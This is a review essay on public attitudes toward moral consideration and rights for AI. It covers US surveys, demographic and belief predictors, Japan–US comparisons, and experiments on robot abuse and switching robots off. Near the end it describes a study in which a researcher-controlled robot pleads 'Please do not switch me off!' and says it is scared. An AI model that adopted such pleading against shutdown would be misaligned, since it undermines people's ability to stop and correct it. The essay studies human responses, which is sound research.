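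Social habit may also explain some of the moral concern people express for AIs. Anthis and colleagues describe research from the 1990s onwards showing that people apply etiquette, stereotypes and other social norms to computers without consciously believing that the computers are like people. Someone who agrees that AIs deserve respect, as 55.7% did with no mention of sentience, may only be extending the good manners that lead users to say "please" and "thank you" to machines. Such habits can become serious, however. Ladak and colleagues cite a study in which users of the companion chatbot Replika felt guilty about causing its "death" by deleting the app, and about failing to give it enough emotional support. It is harder to tell whether those users believed that Replika could feel or had just formed the kind of relationship in which guilt comes naturally.

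Causation may also run the other way, with concern leading people to see a mind. In a study by Tanibe and co-authors, reported by Ladak and colleagues, watching someone help a damaged robot made people think it more capable of experience and more deserving of moral consideration. Ladak and colleagues also review studies in which people gave visibly damaged robots more moral consideration than intact ones, though damage doesn't change a robot's ability to feel. The effect of an emotional connection in Ladak and Caviola's experiments also suggests that concern can come first.

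Many people condemn torturing AIs without thinking that any AI can feel. Reverse causation, in which concern leads to belief, can't explain this gap because it would tend to close it. But reverse causation does make correlations hard to interpret. If a survey found that people who care about their chatbot also think it is conscious, they might care because they believe it is conscious, or believe it is conscious to justify caring. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving some new users evidence against the chatbot's consciousness and others an experience that builds attachment, then measuring belief and concern in both groups some weeks later.

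## Who supports moral consideration for AI

Younger and more liberal Americans tend to show more moral concern for AI than older and more conservative ones, but the differences are small. Beliefs about machines predict concern much better than age or politics, partly because some of those beliefs are almost the same as moral concern.

### Age, race, politics and sex

In the Center Square poll, 21% of voters aged 18 to 29 and 24% of Black voters favoured eventual legal rights or personhood for AI, compared with 11% of all voters, according to The Lion. Among Black voters, 62% wanted AI to remain a tool under human control and 14% were unsure. Even if each group made up only a tenth of the 2,585 interviews, the margin of error on its figure would be about five points before weighting, so chance is unlikely to explain either gap. Black Americans are younger on average than white Americans, so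 age may explain some of the racial difference.

Regression can separate overlapping traits by estimating how an attitude differs between people who differ on one trait but match on the others. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* reports separate regressions on the 2021 and 2023 main waves of AIMS and on the 2023 supplement. The table shows the effects of the four strongest predictors. An effect of 0.25 means that when a trait is one standard deviation higher (the typical distance from the average), the attitude score is a quarter of a standard deviation higher. A dash means the researchers listed no effect of at least 0.1. Where both surveys have a figure, the table shows the main survey's.

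| Attitude | Reads or watches more about AI | Older | More conservative | Male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral concern for sentient AIs | +0.25 | – | −0.12 | – |
| Moral concern for AIs in general | +0.26 | – | −0.11 | – |
| Support for protecting AIs | +0.25 | −0.11 | – | – |
| Concern if language models could suffer | +0.23 | −0.17 | −0.10 | – |
| Seeing a mind in current AIs | +0.26 | −0.13 | – | – |
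| Belief that AIs should be subservient | – | +0.17 | +0.11 | – |
| Support for bans on sentience-related technology | −0.10 | – | +0.17 | −0.14 |

The cut-off makes the pattern look tidier than it is, because an effect of 0.11 appears as a number and one of 0.09 appears as a dash.

Several studies have found this age difference. In the 2023 main wave, 25.6% of people aged 18 to 35 thought that some current AI was sentient, compared with 10.7% of those aged 55 or older. Pauketat and Anthis found a similar pattern in *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences*, a survey of 283 Americans from Prolific. On a scale from 1 to 5, support for AI rights policies averaged 2.68 among people aged 18 to 25, 2.63 among those 26 to 41, 2.20 among those 42 to 57 and 1.81 among those 58 to 76, though the oldest group had only 22 people. All four averages were below the midpoint of 3,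 so young people are better described as less opposed than as supportive.

The evidence on politics is less consistent. Conservatives showed less concern for AI in the AIMS models, and Martínez and Winter found that liberals wanted more legal protection for sentient AI. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2025) found in *World-making for a future with sentient AI* that political orientation also predicted every forecast they studied about a future with sentient AI. Yet the Center Square poll found no gap between the parties.

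The AIMS effect may be too small for the poll to detect. If the average Democrat and the average Republican are 1.5 standard deviations apart in political orientation, and concern for AI follows a bell curve, then with overall support at 11%, an effect of −0.12 would produce a gap of about three points between the parties. The margin of error on that gap, with 1,013 Democrats and 915 Republicans polled, is also about three points. In addition, the poll offered human control as the alternative to rights, and human control may appeal equally to both parties.

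Conservatives showed less moral concern for AI than liberals but more support for banning sentient AI. This fits the evidence that people who want such bans are mostly afraid for humans.

Sex predicted caution about AI but not moral concern for it. Women were more likely than men to support bans on sentience-related technology and a slowdown in AI development. Men trusted AI more and reported more positive emotions towards it, such as excitement and admiration. Sex had no effect of 0.1 or more on any measure of moral concern, and Pauketat and Anthis found no significant difference either.

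Race, education and religion were not among the four strongest predictors in AIMS. Pauketat and Anthis found that these factors and income had no significant effect on willingness to exclude AI from moral concern. They compared white respondents with everyone else, so the study could easily have missed a difference specific to Black Americans. Poorer people may be slightly more sympathetic. In Pauketat and colleagues' comparison of the Ipsos and Prolific samples, Prolific's lower incomes alone would have put its respondents about 0.06 points higher on a seven-point scale for the treatment of sentient AI.

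### Beliefs about machines

Pauketat and Anthis designed their study to look beyond demographics. They took traits from research on prejudice between human groups and on attitudes to animals, added traits specific to technology, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

One of their main outcomes was moral exclusion, which they measured by reversing the scores on statements such as "I believe that considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings too". The average was 5 on a 1 to 7 scale, so most people leaned towards exclusion. Another main outcome was how much mind people expected future AIs to have. The table gives standardised effects. An asterisk marks effects that were not significant, or lost significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

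| Predictor | Excluding AIs from moral concern | Seeing a mind in future AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Substratism | +0.48 | −0.30 |
| Techno-animism | −0.38 | +0.28 |
| Identifying as a science fiction fan | −0.36 | +0.30 |
| Positive emotions towards AIs | −0.29 | +0.19 |
| Frequent contact with AIs or material about them | −0.19 | +0.19 |
| Seeing humans and AIs as closely connected | −0.15 | +0.18 |
| Human-centred views among people close to them | +0.15 | −0.03* |
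| Conservative politics | +0.17* | −0.01* |
| Older age | +0.12* | −0.15* |
| Tendency to see human qualities in nonhumans | −0.07* | +0.08* |
| Affinity for technology | −0.04* | −0.02* |

The sizes are not strictly comparable because the researchers added the predictors in stages, and each figure controls only for predictors added at the same stage or earlier. They added science fiction fandom before techno-animism and substratism, so its figure includes any predictive power it shares with them.

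Substratism, the view that a being counts for less because it is made of silicon, had the largest effect. But the scale for it includes the statement "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans". That is nearly the same as saying that AIs deserve less moral consideration, so the strong link between the two views doesn't explain either of them.

In the 2023 AIMS data, 74.5% also agreed with that statement, and 54.2% agreed that humans have the right to use artificial beings however they want, up from 48.5% in 2021. Someone can agree that AIs count for less and still condemn torturing them. A right to use AIs in any way is harder to reconcile with welfare standards, yet most people with an opinion supported such standards for sentient AIs in the same wave. Part of the conflict may come from the wording, because the statement about use does not mention sentience.

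*Substratism*, a preprint based on five preregistered studies, reports that people grant AIs little moral concern even when researchers describe them as indistinguishable from humans, and treats this as a moral bias. Whether it is a bias depends on people's reasons. Someone who thinks that only living tissue can feel pain may be mistaken about which beings suffer without being biased against AIs. A cleaner test of bias would have respondents assume that an AI feels exactly what a human feels, then check whether they still rank it lower.

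Pauketat and Anthis expected people who favor social hierarchy to give AIs less moral consideration, because that preference is associated with racism and with ranking humans far above animals. The preference had almost no effect (0.02) and correlated only weakly (0.16) with substratism, which is prejudice based on what a being is made of. Most respondents opposed hierarchy, so the study was a weak test. Still, the result is some reason to doubt that indifference to AI is ordinary prejudice applied to a new target.

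Techno-animism is the belief that technological objects can have something like a soul or life force. The AIMS measure of it includes the statement "Artificial beings contain a spirit". According to Pauketat and colleagues, techno-animism predicted moral consideration in the 2021 wave more strongly and consistently than the tendency to see human qualities in machines, which gets much more attention from researchers and the press. Being religious had no significant effect in the Prolific study, so the people who attribute spirits to machines are not simply religious people.

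Acquiescence may have inflated the effect of techno-animism. Respondents who agree with every statement will agree that machines have spirits and that fairness applies to them, which links the two answers even if neither belief affects the other. Acquiescence would instead weaken the negative link that Pauketat and Anthis found between substratism and support for fairness toward AIs, because these respondents would endorse both.

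The same habit could explain an odd result about social norms. In 2021, AIMS respondents who agreed that most people important to them think AIs cannot have feelings also showed more moral concern for AIs and more caution about developing sentient AI. The Prolific study found the opposite for moral concern, with human-centred norms predicting more exclusion. Pauketat and colleagues point out that AIMS measured norms with a single statement, which makes the result unreliable.

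Affinity for technology made no significant difference to exclusion or to how much mind people saw in future AIs. Affinity is measured with statements such as "I relate well to technology and machines", which someone can agree with while seeing machines purely as tools. Emotions towards AI mattered more, but the emotions people report are not mainly sympathetic. In the 2023 supplement, awe scored highest of six positive emotions, at 3.90 out of 7, and compassion lowest, at 3.02.

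### Concern for animals

Americans who care more about animals also tend to care somewhat more about AI. In the 2021 AIMS data, all the indices of moral consideration for AIs, animals and the environment correlated positively with one another, and being vegan predicted more concern for AIs. These results fit the idea of moral spillover, in which concern for one group extends to others.

The result for vegans probably rests on very few people. In the 2024 Ipsos sample, 0.5% were vegan, and the same share of the 1,232 respondents in 2021 would have been about six people. Pauketat and Anthis grouped together everyone who avoids some animal products and found no significant difference between this group and meat-eaters in how much they excluded AIs from moral consideration.

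Respondents also completed a 12-item version of the Moral Expansiveness Scale. People with wider moral circles were more supportive of AI rights policies, but the correlation was only 0.30, and two of the 12 items were robots and AIs, which would have raised the correlation. Many people with very wide moral circles therefore leave machines out, while some with narrow ones include them.

### Experience with AI

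Exposure to AI was the strongest predictor of moral concern for AI in the AIMS models, and people who read or watched more about AI showed more concern. Yet Prolific respondents, who had more exposure than Ipsos respondents, showed less concern. In 2024, 43% of Prolific respondents owned an AI or robotic device and 31% worked with one, compared with 29% and 19% of Ipsos respondents.

Both findings can be true because one compares people within the same sample and the other compares two samples. Exposure can go with more concern in each sample while one sample starts from a lower level. The published figures allow a rough illustration. Average exposure was 1.43 in the Ipsos sample and 1.90 in the Prolific sample. The decomposition by Pauketat and colleagues implies that this difference should have raised Prolific's average concern by 9.1% of the actual gap of 0.43 points, or about 0.04 points.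 That works out at 0.083 points of concern for each point of exposure. Setting aside all other traits, the two averages are then

$$\text{Ipsos: } 2.82+0.083\times 1.43\approx 2.94$$

$$\text{Prolific: } 2.35+0.083\times 1.90\approx 2.51$$

At the same level of exposure, a Prolific respondent would score about 0.47 points lower than an Ipsos respondent. If the exposure scale ran from 0 (never) to 5 (daily), as it did in the Prolific study, moving from never to daily would add only about 0.42 points. The gap between the panels may exist because their members use survey scales differently, or because of an unmeasured trait.

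AIMS measured exposure to AI in three ways: how often people read or watch material about AI, how often they interact with it, and how many experiences they have had from a list that includes talking to an AI. These measures overlap (the reported correlations are between 0.54 and 0.58), so the models include only reading and watching, which predicted attitudes best. Choosing the best of three predictors tends to overstate its effect a little.

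The measure of reading and watching covers films, comics, news and academic papers, so a science fiction fan who has never used a chatbot could score higher than someone who uses one all day at work. Science fiction fans were less likely to exclude AIs in the Prolific study, so some of the apparent effect of exposure may come from liking stories in which machines have feelings.

Direct contact with AI may still matter in some settings, though owning a device did not predict concern in AIMS. Anthis and colleagues describe an experiment by Patric Spence and co-authors, who showed 167 students a video of a human or a robot asking them to sign a petition for robot rights. Overall, 46% said they would sign, whoever was asking, and students with prior experience of robots were more likely to say so. The Replika users who felt guilty about deleting their chatbots had much closer contact. But people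 choose whether to use a companion app and how long to keep it, and those who already find it easy to see a chatbot as someone are probably more likely to stay, so their concern may predate the relationship.

### How much the predictors explain

Pauketat and Anthis's predictors together accounted for 70% of the variation in moral exclusion, which is very high for a study of attitudes. Demographics and frequency of contact with AI together accounted for 13%, and psychological traits accounted for the other 57 points. Those traits include substratism and positive emotions such as respect and compassion, which overlap with moral consideration itself. The same predictors explained only 17% of the variation in how wide people's moral circles were overall.

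Even the 13% is generous. Adding any predictor to a model makes it fit the sample slightly better, whether or not it matters in the population. The usual adjustment for the number of predictors, here 14 for 282 people, gives

$$1-(1-0.13)\times\frac{281}{267}\approx 0.08$$

or about 8%.

The AIMS effects are of a similar size. If predictors are unrelated to one another, the square of each standardised effect is the share of variation that it explains. Reading and watching material about AI would then explain about 6% of the variation in moral concern for sentient AIs, and political orientation about 1.5%. Treating the effect of politics as a simple correlation, and assuming that both traits follow bell curves, the chance that the more liberal of two randomly chosen Americans is also the more concerned about AI is

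$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin(0.12)}{\pi}\approx 0.54$$

People's politics predict their concern for AI only slightly better than a coin toss, so most differences in that concern must have little to do with politics.

Changing a trait that strongly predicts support would not necessarily change people's opinions. Getting people to watch more science fiction might do nothing if fans like the genre because they were already open to the idea of machines with feelings. Persuading people to give up substratism might amount to persuading them to care about AI, in which case the correlation doesn't help advocates work out how to do it.

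These surveys can't distinguish the effect of being young from the effect of having been born recently. If people grow less sympathetic to AI as they age, today's young adults will end up with views like those of today's older adults, and overall support may stay the same. If each generation keeps its views, support will rise as younger generations replace older ones. Repeated AIMS waves could eventually separate these effects by tracking people born in the same years, but three years of published trend data is not enough.

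## Differences between countries and cultures

Most of the data on public support for AI rights come from Americans. The AIMS survey, the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, Martínez and Winter's study of legal protection, and the polls for The Center Square and Verasight all sampled people in the United States. Lima and colleagues worked in South Korea and Hong Kong but recruited Americans for their study of eleven rights.

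Research elsewhere mostly compares two or three countries at a time and covers topics other than rights, such as whether it is acceptable to mistreat a robot. The most informative studies, which compare Japan with the United States, suggest that Japanese adults object more than Americans to mistreating robots and are less inclined to take advantage of an AI. There is only weak evidence for the popular explanation that Shinto and Buddhist traditions lead people in Japan to see a soul in machines.

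Larger international datasets cover different subjects. *Conditional Values*, a preprint by Flanders and Nungsari (2026), analysed provisional World Values Survey data on whether 40,960 people in 24 country samples thought AI was good or bad for humanity. General optimism about science and technology predicted their answers best. When the researchers grouped people by their broader values, the share with a favourable view ranged from 49.1% to 62.2%. These results don't show who supports AI rights, since people can think AI is good for humanity because it is a useful tool.

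*The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) scores 31 jurisdictions on how prepared they are for the possibility of sentient AI. The United Kingdom ranks first with 49 out of 100, partly because of a 2022 law that recognises animal sentience. But the scores are expert judgments made with the help of a language model, and the public surveys Rost cites to argue for the index are American.

### Mistreating robots in Japan and the United States

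*Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots* (Ikari, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 1,802 American and 1,979 Japanese adults up to age 60. Participants saw pictures of three humanoid robots and then rated 13 scenes from 1 (completely acceptable) to 7 (completely unacceptable). In some scenes a person attacks a robot, for example by swerving a car to run it over. In others the person insults it, for example by saying it is too ugly to stand at an entrance. The scenes don't mention whether the robot can feel anything.

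Japanese participants objected more, by about half a standard deviation. The two countries still overlap a great deal. If answers in both follow bell curves, the chance that a randomly chosen Japanese participant objected more than a randomly chosen American is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.25-(-0.27)}{\sqrt{0.77^2+1.14^2}}\right)=\Phi(0.38)\approx 0.65$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value, 0.25 and −0.27 are the two countries' average scores, and 0.77 and 1.14 are their standard deviations. The similar calculation for politics and moral concern in the AIMS data gave 0.54, so country predicts these ratings better than politics predicts Americans' concern for AI. The published averages are standardised, which means that they show how far apart the countries are but not whether the average American finds the scenes acceptable.

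Ikari and colleagues also estimated how religious belief and related values predicted objections within each country, after controlling for traits such as age, sex, education and empathy. The table gives standardised effects.

| Predictor | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in God, spirits and other supernatural things | −0.07 | +0.08 |
| Human-centred views | −0.22 | −0.06 |
| Animism | −0.06 | +0.19 |

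The paper prints the Japanese figure for human-centred views without its minus sign, but the text describes the effect as negative. Religious belief had small effects in opposite directions in the two countries.

Women in the combined sample objected more than men by about 0.3 standard deviations, a larger effect than any in the table. People with more experience of robots, including films and other media about them, objected slightly less. In AIMS, by contrast, sex did not predict moral concern, and people who had more exposure to AI reported more concern. Both results can be right, because judging scenes of cruelty is a different task from rating concern for named types of AI.

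### Taking advantage of a cooperative AI

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) studied behaviour by having 600 people in Japan each play one of two games for small sums of money, with either a person or an AI as partner. They compared the results with earlier data on 604 Americans.

In the Trust game, the first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves and none for their partner. Second players therefore knew their partner had already cooperated, and in Japan they could gain an extra ¥60 by taking advantage of it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or act selfishly. The table shows the share who cooperated.

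| Game | Japan: human partner | Japan: AI partner | US: human partner | US: AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

Americans in the Trust game were less than half as likely to return an AI's cooperation as a person's. In Japan the gap was ten percentage points and not statistically significant. Players who had exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt afterwards on a scale from 0 to 6, averaging 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Americans who had exploited a person averaged 1.5.

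Karpus and colleagues write that the exploitation of cooperative AI is "absent in Japan", a stronger claim than their data support. Across the two games, among Japanese players who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 61% cooperated with an AI and 69% with a person. The researchers calculate that their study had only a 23% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. There is better evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States, but it comes mainly from the Trust game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the difference between the countries was in the same direction but could easily be due to chance.

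Karpus and colleagues suggest that some Japanese players may have thought a person would receive the AI's points, although no one received them and the instructions did not suggest that anyone would. They also suggest that Japanese players may worry more about their reputation, even when their partner is a machine. Neither motive would involve concern for the AI.

An earlier experiment gives some reason to doubt that Japan is an exception. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (de Melo and Terada, 2019) found that people cooperated less with machines than with humans. The ethnicity of the machine's virtual face reduced this bias among both Japanese and American participants, so the Japanese participants must have shown it too.

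### Does animism explain the difference?

*Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2022) describes animism as a common explanation for why East Asians supposedly see more of a mind in robots than Westerners do. Shinto, Japan's traditional religion, treats humans as part of nature and allows that objects can have souls, whereas in Genesis God makes humans in his own image and gives them dominion over other creatures. People who grow up with Shinto ideas may therefore distinguish less sharply between humans and machines, and find it easier to think that a robot deserves care.

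If animism explains the difference in concern, Japanese people should be more animist than Americans. Ikari and colleagues measured animism with statements about objects having souls and about feeling attached to things as if they were people, along with a questionnaire on how much people see human qualities in nonhumans. The two countries' average scores were only 0.02 standard deviations apart. A gap that small can't explain the half-standard-deviation difference in how people judge the mistreatment of robots.

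In the same data, people in Japan with stronger animist beliefs objected more to mistreating robots, while people in the United States with stronger animist beliefs objected slightly less. Perhaps Japanese people apply animist ideas to robots and Americans don't. Ikari and colleagues suggest that Americans who are used to a sharp line between humans and machines may reject robots that seem too human, but they did not test this, and the American effect is small.

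A defender of the animism explanation could object that the measure may have missed the beliefs on which Japan differs most. Ikari and colleagues left out a set of statements about divinity in nature because it was too close to Shinto, which made the comparison between the countries fairer.

The other half of the religious explanation is that Christianity makes Americans more human-centred. Ikari and colleagues call human-centred views "the main driver" of the difference between the countries. Their own figures suggest otherwise. Americans scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on these views, and the effect of the views on objections was −0.22 in the United States, so they would account for only

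$$\frac{0.34\times 0.22}{0.52}\approx 14\%$$

of the difference. With the weaker Japanese effect the share falls to about 4%.

Evidence from other Asian countries is mixed. *Imagining Others' Minds* cites a study in which adults in China and India saw more human qualities in nonhumans than Americans did. The same questionnaire had shown no gap between Japan and the United States. *How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance* reports that Chinese participants saw a service robot as more human than Americans did, and attributes this to animism based on earlier work. But Karpus and colleagues cite research in which people in China found it more acceptable to mistreat automated vehicles than vehicles with human drivers.

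Studies conflict on whether Japanese people have more positive general attitudes to robots than people in other countries. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) reviews research in which Japanese participants were more positive about robots than British or Korean ones. In other studies it reviews, Japanese participants worried more about the social impact of robots than Americans and Dutch people did, and accepted and trusted robots less than Germans did. One team found that Japanese people reported warmer feelings towards robots than Americans did, but that both groups showed a similar preference for humans on an implicit association test, which infers attitudes from how quickly people pair words and pictures.

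Several researchers suggest exposure to robots as an alternative explanation to religion. Japan has heroic robots such as Astro Boy in its popular culture and is a major manufacturer of robots. According to Diana and colleagues, Christoph Bartneck and his co-authors argue that the same exposure could also make people more worried, because they know more about what robots can and can't do. The explanation is hard to test because it could account for both warmth and worry. Japanese and American participants in Ikari and colleagues' survey reported the same amount of exposure, though the researchers note that some Japanese participants may not have counted cartoon characters such as Doraemon as robots.

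Beliefs about whether robots and AI can feel may help explain differences between countries. Karpus and colleagues cite a study in which people in Japan were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can feel fear, pleasure and pain, and more willing to treat them as targets of moral judgment. This explanation would fit the evidence that people show more concern for an AI when it is described as able to feel. It would not explain where the belief comes from, and religion is only one possibility.

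Some of the conflict between studies may come from scales that run from negative to positive. Someone who sees a robot as both a strong ally and a serious enemy would land in the middle of such a scale, next to someone who has no feelings about robots. *Robots are friends as well as foes* (Dang and Liu, 2021) therefore measured the two views separately among American and Chinese participants, who judged robots with either high or low mental abilities. Robots with high mental abilities produced more mixed feelings, and Americans had more mixed feelings than Chinese participants. A simple ranking of countries from hostile to friendly would hide this difference. The result also fits the American evidence that people see AI with subjective experience as both more deserving of protection and more dangerous.

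### Why countries are hard to compare

Translation can change the meaning of a survey question. German has no everyday word for "sentient", and a translator might choose *empfindungsfähig* ("capable of sensation"), which some readers would take to include sight and touch as well as suffering. Words for "rights" can also sound more legal in some languages than in others. Support fell by at least 0.39 standard deviations when Lima and colleagues called protection from cruelty a "right". That drop is not much smaller than the gap of 0.54 between Japan and the United States in Ikari and colleagues' survey, so a change of wording could create or hide a national difference.

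The published materials of both Japanese–American studies contain items whose meaning differs between the two languages. In Ikari and colleagues' list of questions, the English statement that man is "the most significant entity in the universe" becomes, in Japanese, a statement that humans are the most important species on Earth, which is easier to agree with. Japanese participants still scored lower on human-centred views, so the real gap may be larger than the published one.

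The example from Karpus and colleagues may matter more. Their English instructions said the AI was being developed to be "sensitive to outcomes of its decisions" in a similar way to humans. The Japanese version uses *ki ni suru*, which usually means to care or worry about something. Players in Japan may have felt guiltier partly because this wording made the AI sound more like a person. The researchers translated key passages back into English to check the meaning, but back-translation can miss differences in tone.

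People in different countries also use rating scales differently. In Ikari and colleagues' data, Japanese answers were less spread out than American ones on seven of the eight measures, which could mean that Japanese participants avoided the ends of the scales. This could make the gap in objections look larger or smaller, depending on which side of the midpoint each country's average lies, which the standardised figures don't show. Karpus and colleagues checked for the same habit and found that Japanese players were as willing as Americans to report extreme emotions after both partners had cooperated.

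Careless answers can also produce a difference between countries. Ikari and colleagues removed 222 Americans but only 46 Japanese participants, for problems such as missing values or typing "11579" where the survey asked for words. If careless answers were also more common among the remaining Americans, and most attentive people rated the scenes as unacceptable, random clicking would have pulled the American average down towards the middle.

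Asking the same people about other beings can partly address this problem. If Japanese respondents also objected more than Americans to insulting a person or kicking a dog, their higher ratings for robots might reflect stricter standards of behavior in general. Ikari and colleagues didn't ask about harm to humans because they thought it would make an already complex survey harder to interpret. They controlled for empathy instead, but someone can score low on empathy and still think rudeness is wrong.

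The online samples also differed from the national populations. About 43% of Ikari and colleagues' Japanese participants lived in Kanto, the region around Tokyo, compared with about a third of Japan's population. More than a quarter of their American participants had a graduate or professional degree, compared with about one in seven American adults. Karpus and colleagues recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, and 69% of their participants were men. If women in Japan are more protective of robots, as Ikari and colleagues' results suggest, a more balanced sample might have cooperated with the AI even more.

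Dropout rates can also differ between countries. In Diana and colleagues' study, 158 of 280 Dutch recruits (56%) completed the main tasks, compared with 162 of 389 Japanese recruits (42%). If the people who dropped out were less interested in robots, the remaining Japanese participants would seem keener on robots than the Japanese public.

The most basic problem is that many studies described as evidence on accepting robots measure whether people like robots or feel comfortable near them. Most of these studies use the Negative Attitude Towards Robots Scale, which includes statements about feeling nervous when operating a robot in front of others and about robots being a bad influence on children. Someone could agree with both statements and still think it wrong to torture a sentient machine.

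PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* describes two studies by Dunigan Folk and his colleagues, one of 675 students in Canada and one of 984 adults in China, Japan and the United States. According to the abstract in New Savanna's *There is cultural variability in attitudes toward chatbots* (2025), students from East Asian backgrounds expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than students from European backgrounds did, and were more approving of someone else bonding with one. Because all the students were at university in Canada, differences in translation or in the chatbots available are unlikely to explain the result. However, Folk and his colleagues asked only about companionship, and people can enjoy a chatbot's company without thinking they owe it anything.

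## Whether people act on their stated concern

The attitude–behaviour gap is the difference between what people say they value and what they do. People can treat AI better or worse than their stated views suggest. Many people who doubt that AI can feel anything hesitate to hurt one that begs them to stop. Most Americans say sentient AI deserves respect, yet in games played for money, many take advantage of an AI they expect to treat them well. Researchers have mostly studied attitudes in one group and behaviour in another, so the evidence shows more about how the public behaves than about whether concerned people act on their views.

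### Why surveys can't measure the gap

Survey answers are only statements, even when they are about behaviour. When AIMS respondents say they would consider joining a demonstration for sentient AIs, they give up nothing by agreeing, and nobody checks what they do later. In dilemmas where people choose whether to sacrifice a robot, the consequences are also hypothetical. To measure the gap between stated concern and action, researchers would need to record people's views and then put the same people in a situation where acting on those views means giving something up.

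The gap between stated concern and behavior can be wide, as it is for animals. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 91% of the public agreed that society should protect the welfare of animals for their own sake, while 0.5% of the 2024 Ipsos sample were vegan. The two figures come from different samples, and people can eat meat and still want farm animals treated better. Even so, the first figure alone is a poor guide to how Americans eat.

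### Harm on command

Christoph Bartneck's group at the Eindhoven University of Technology ran the harshest tests. *Robot Abuse* (Bartneck, Rosalia and colleagues, 2005) repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment with a robot as the victim. In the original, an experimenter told participants to give a "student" stronger and stronger electric shocks for mistakes in a memory task. The student was an actor who received no shocks but pretended to be in growing pain.

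*Exploring the abuse of robots* (Bartneck and Hu, 2008) reports a version of Milgram's experiment in which a robot received the shocks. Twenty students and university employees taught the robot word combinations and raised the voltage by 15 volts after each shock. The robot shook its arms, showed emotion on its face and begged them to stop in a synthesised voice. If participants wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them up to three times to go on. All 20 reached the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40% in the version of Milgram's experiment that the researchers copied.

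Twenty people is a small sample, but it is enough to show that refusal must be fairly rare under these conditions. The highest refusal rate that would still produce no refusals in one sample of 20 out of every 20 is

$$1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 0.14$$

or about 14%, far below the 60% who stopped before the maximum in Milgram's version. The weakness is in the comparison, because Bartneck's team had no human victim of its own and relied on Milgram's figures from decades earlier. An experiment by Mel Slater's team with a virtual character fell in between. Of the 23 participants who could see the character, 17 (74%) gave the maximum shock.

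Bartneck and Hu then asked 25 students to kill a robot. Each student spent three minutes leading a small crawling robot around with a flashlight. A computer always announced afterward that the robot had not evolved enough intelligence. The experimenter then gave the student a hammer and explained that the robot had to be killed immediately or it might pass on its genes to the next generation. All the students complied, according to a later paper on switching off robots, and 17 of the 25 robots lost at least one piece.

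Many of the students seemed to feel bad about hitting the robots. One called it "inhumane", and in the few videos with sound, almost all of the students giggled or laughed, which Bartneck and Hu compare to the nervous laughter of Milgram's participants. The students hit robots with badly adjusted sensors about three times as often as robots that followed the light well. They may have held back because the better robots seemed more alive, or because they looked more expensive. A single hard blow could also have been meant as a mercy killing, so the number of hits is a poor measure of sympathy.

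These experiments measure obedience as well as concern. Milgram's participants surely thought it wrong to electrocute a person, yet 40% continued to the highest shock. The participants who were told to shock a robot all complied, but they may still have felt some concern for it that was too weak to make them disobey an experimenter in the same room.

People judge the abuse of robots quite severely when someone else is responsible. In *The morality of abusing a robot*, Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) showed participants 16 video clips of violence and abuse against either a human or a robot, and found no significant difference in how moral the behaviour seemed. This is hard to reconcile with the study in which all 20 participants shocked a robot at the maximum level, but condemning a stranger on video takes no courage, and the two studies had different participants.

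### Switching off a robot that objects

People show more reluctance when nobody orders them to do anything. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people, nearly all students at a German university, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. They planned a week's activities with it and answered its questions about their preferences, while a researcher in another room secretly controlled what it said. Then a voice over the loudspeakers told them they could switch the robot off if they liked.

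The researchers randomly varied two things. The robot had been sociable with some participants, telling jokes and describing its likes and dislikes, and had kept to the task with others. After the announcement, it either stayed silent or cried "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared.

When the robot objected to being switched off, 13 of 43 participants (30%) left it on, though with a group this small the true share could be anywhere from about 19% to 45%. When it stayed silent, only one of 42 left it on. The robot's earlier sociability had no significant effect on the choice.

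Of the 43 participants whose robot told them it was afraid, 30 switched it off and 13 left it on. The 13 may not all have done so for the robot's sake. Some said they felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will. Others were curious whether it would go on talking, worried about doing something wrong, or pointed out that they had a choice.

Those who did try to switch it off took longer when it objected. The table gives the average delay in seconds.

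| Earlier interaction | Robot objected | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Sociable | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| Task-focused | 14.4 | 4.3 |

Horstmann and colleagues had expected people to hesitate longest over the sociable robot. They suggest the plea surprised people more coming from a robot that had until then behaved like a machine. If so, much of the delay reflects confusion, so hesitation is a doubtful measure of moral concern. Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues had used it as one in an earlier study, *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, which found that people took three times as long to switch off a robot that had made intelligent and agreeable suggestions during a game.

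The 2018 study also measured attitudes and behaviour in the same people, which is rare. Participants had rated their agreement with statements such as that they would feel paranoid talking to a robot. The objection lengthened the delay among people with relatively positive attitudes to robots, but had no clear effect among those with very negative ones. Stated attitudes therefore did predict how people responded to the objection, although the questions were about feeling at ease with robots, not about what anyone owes them.

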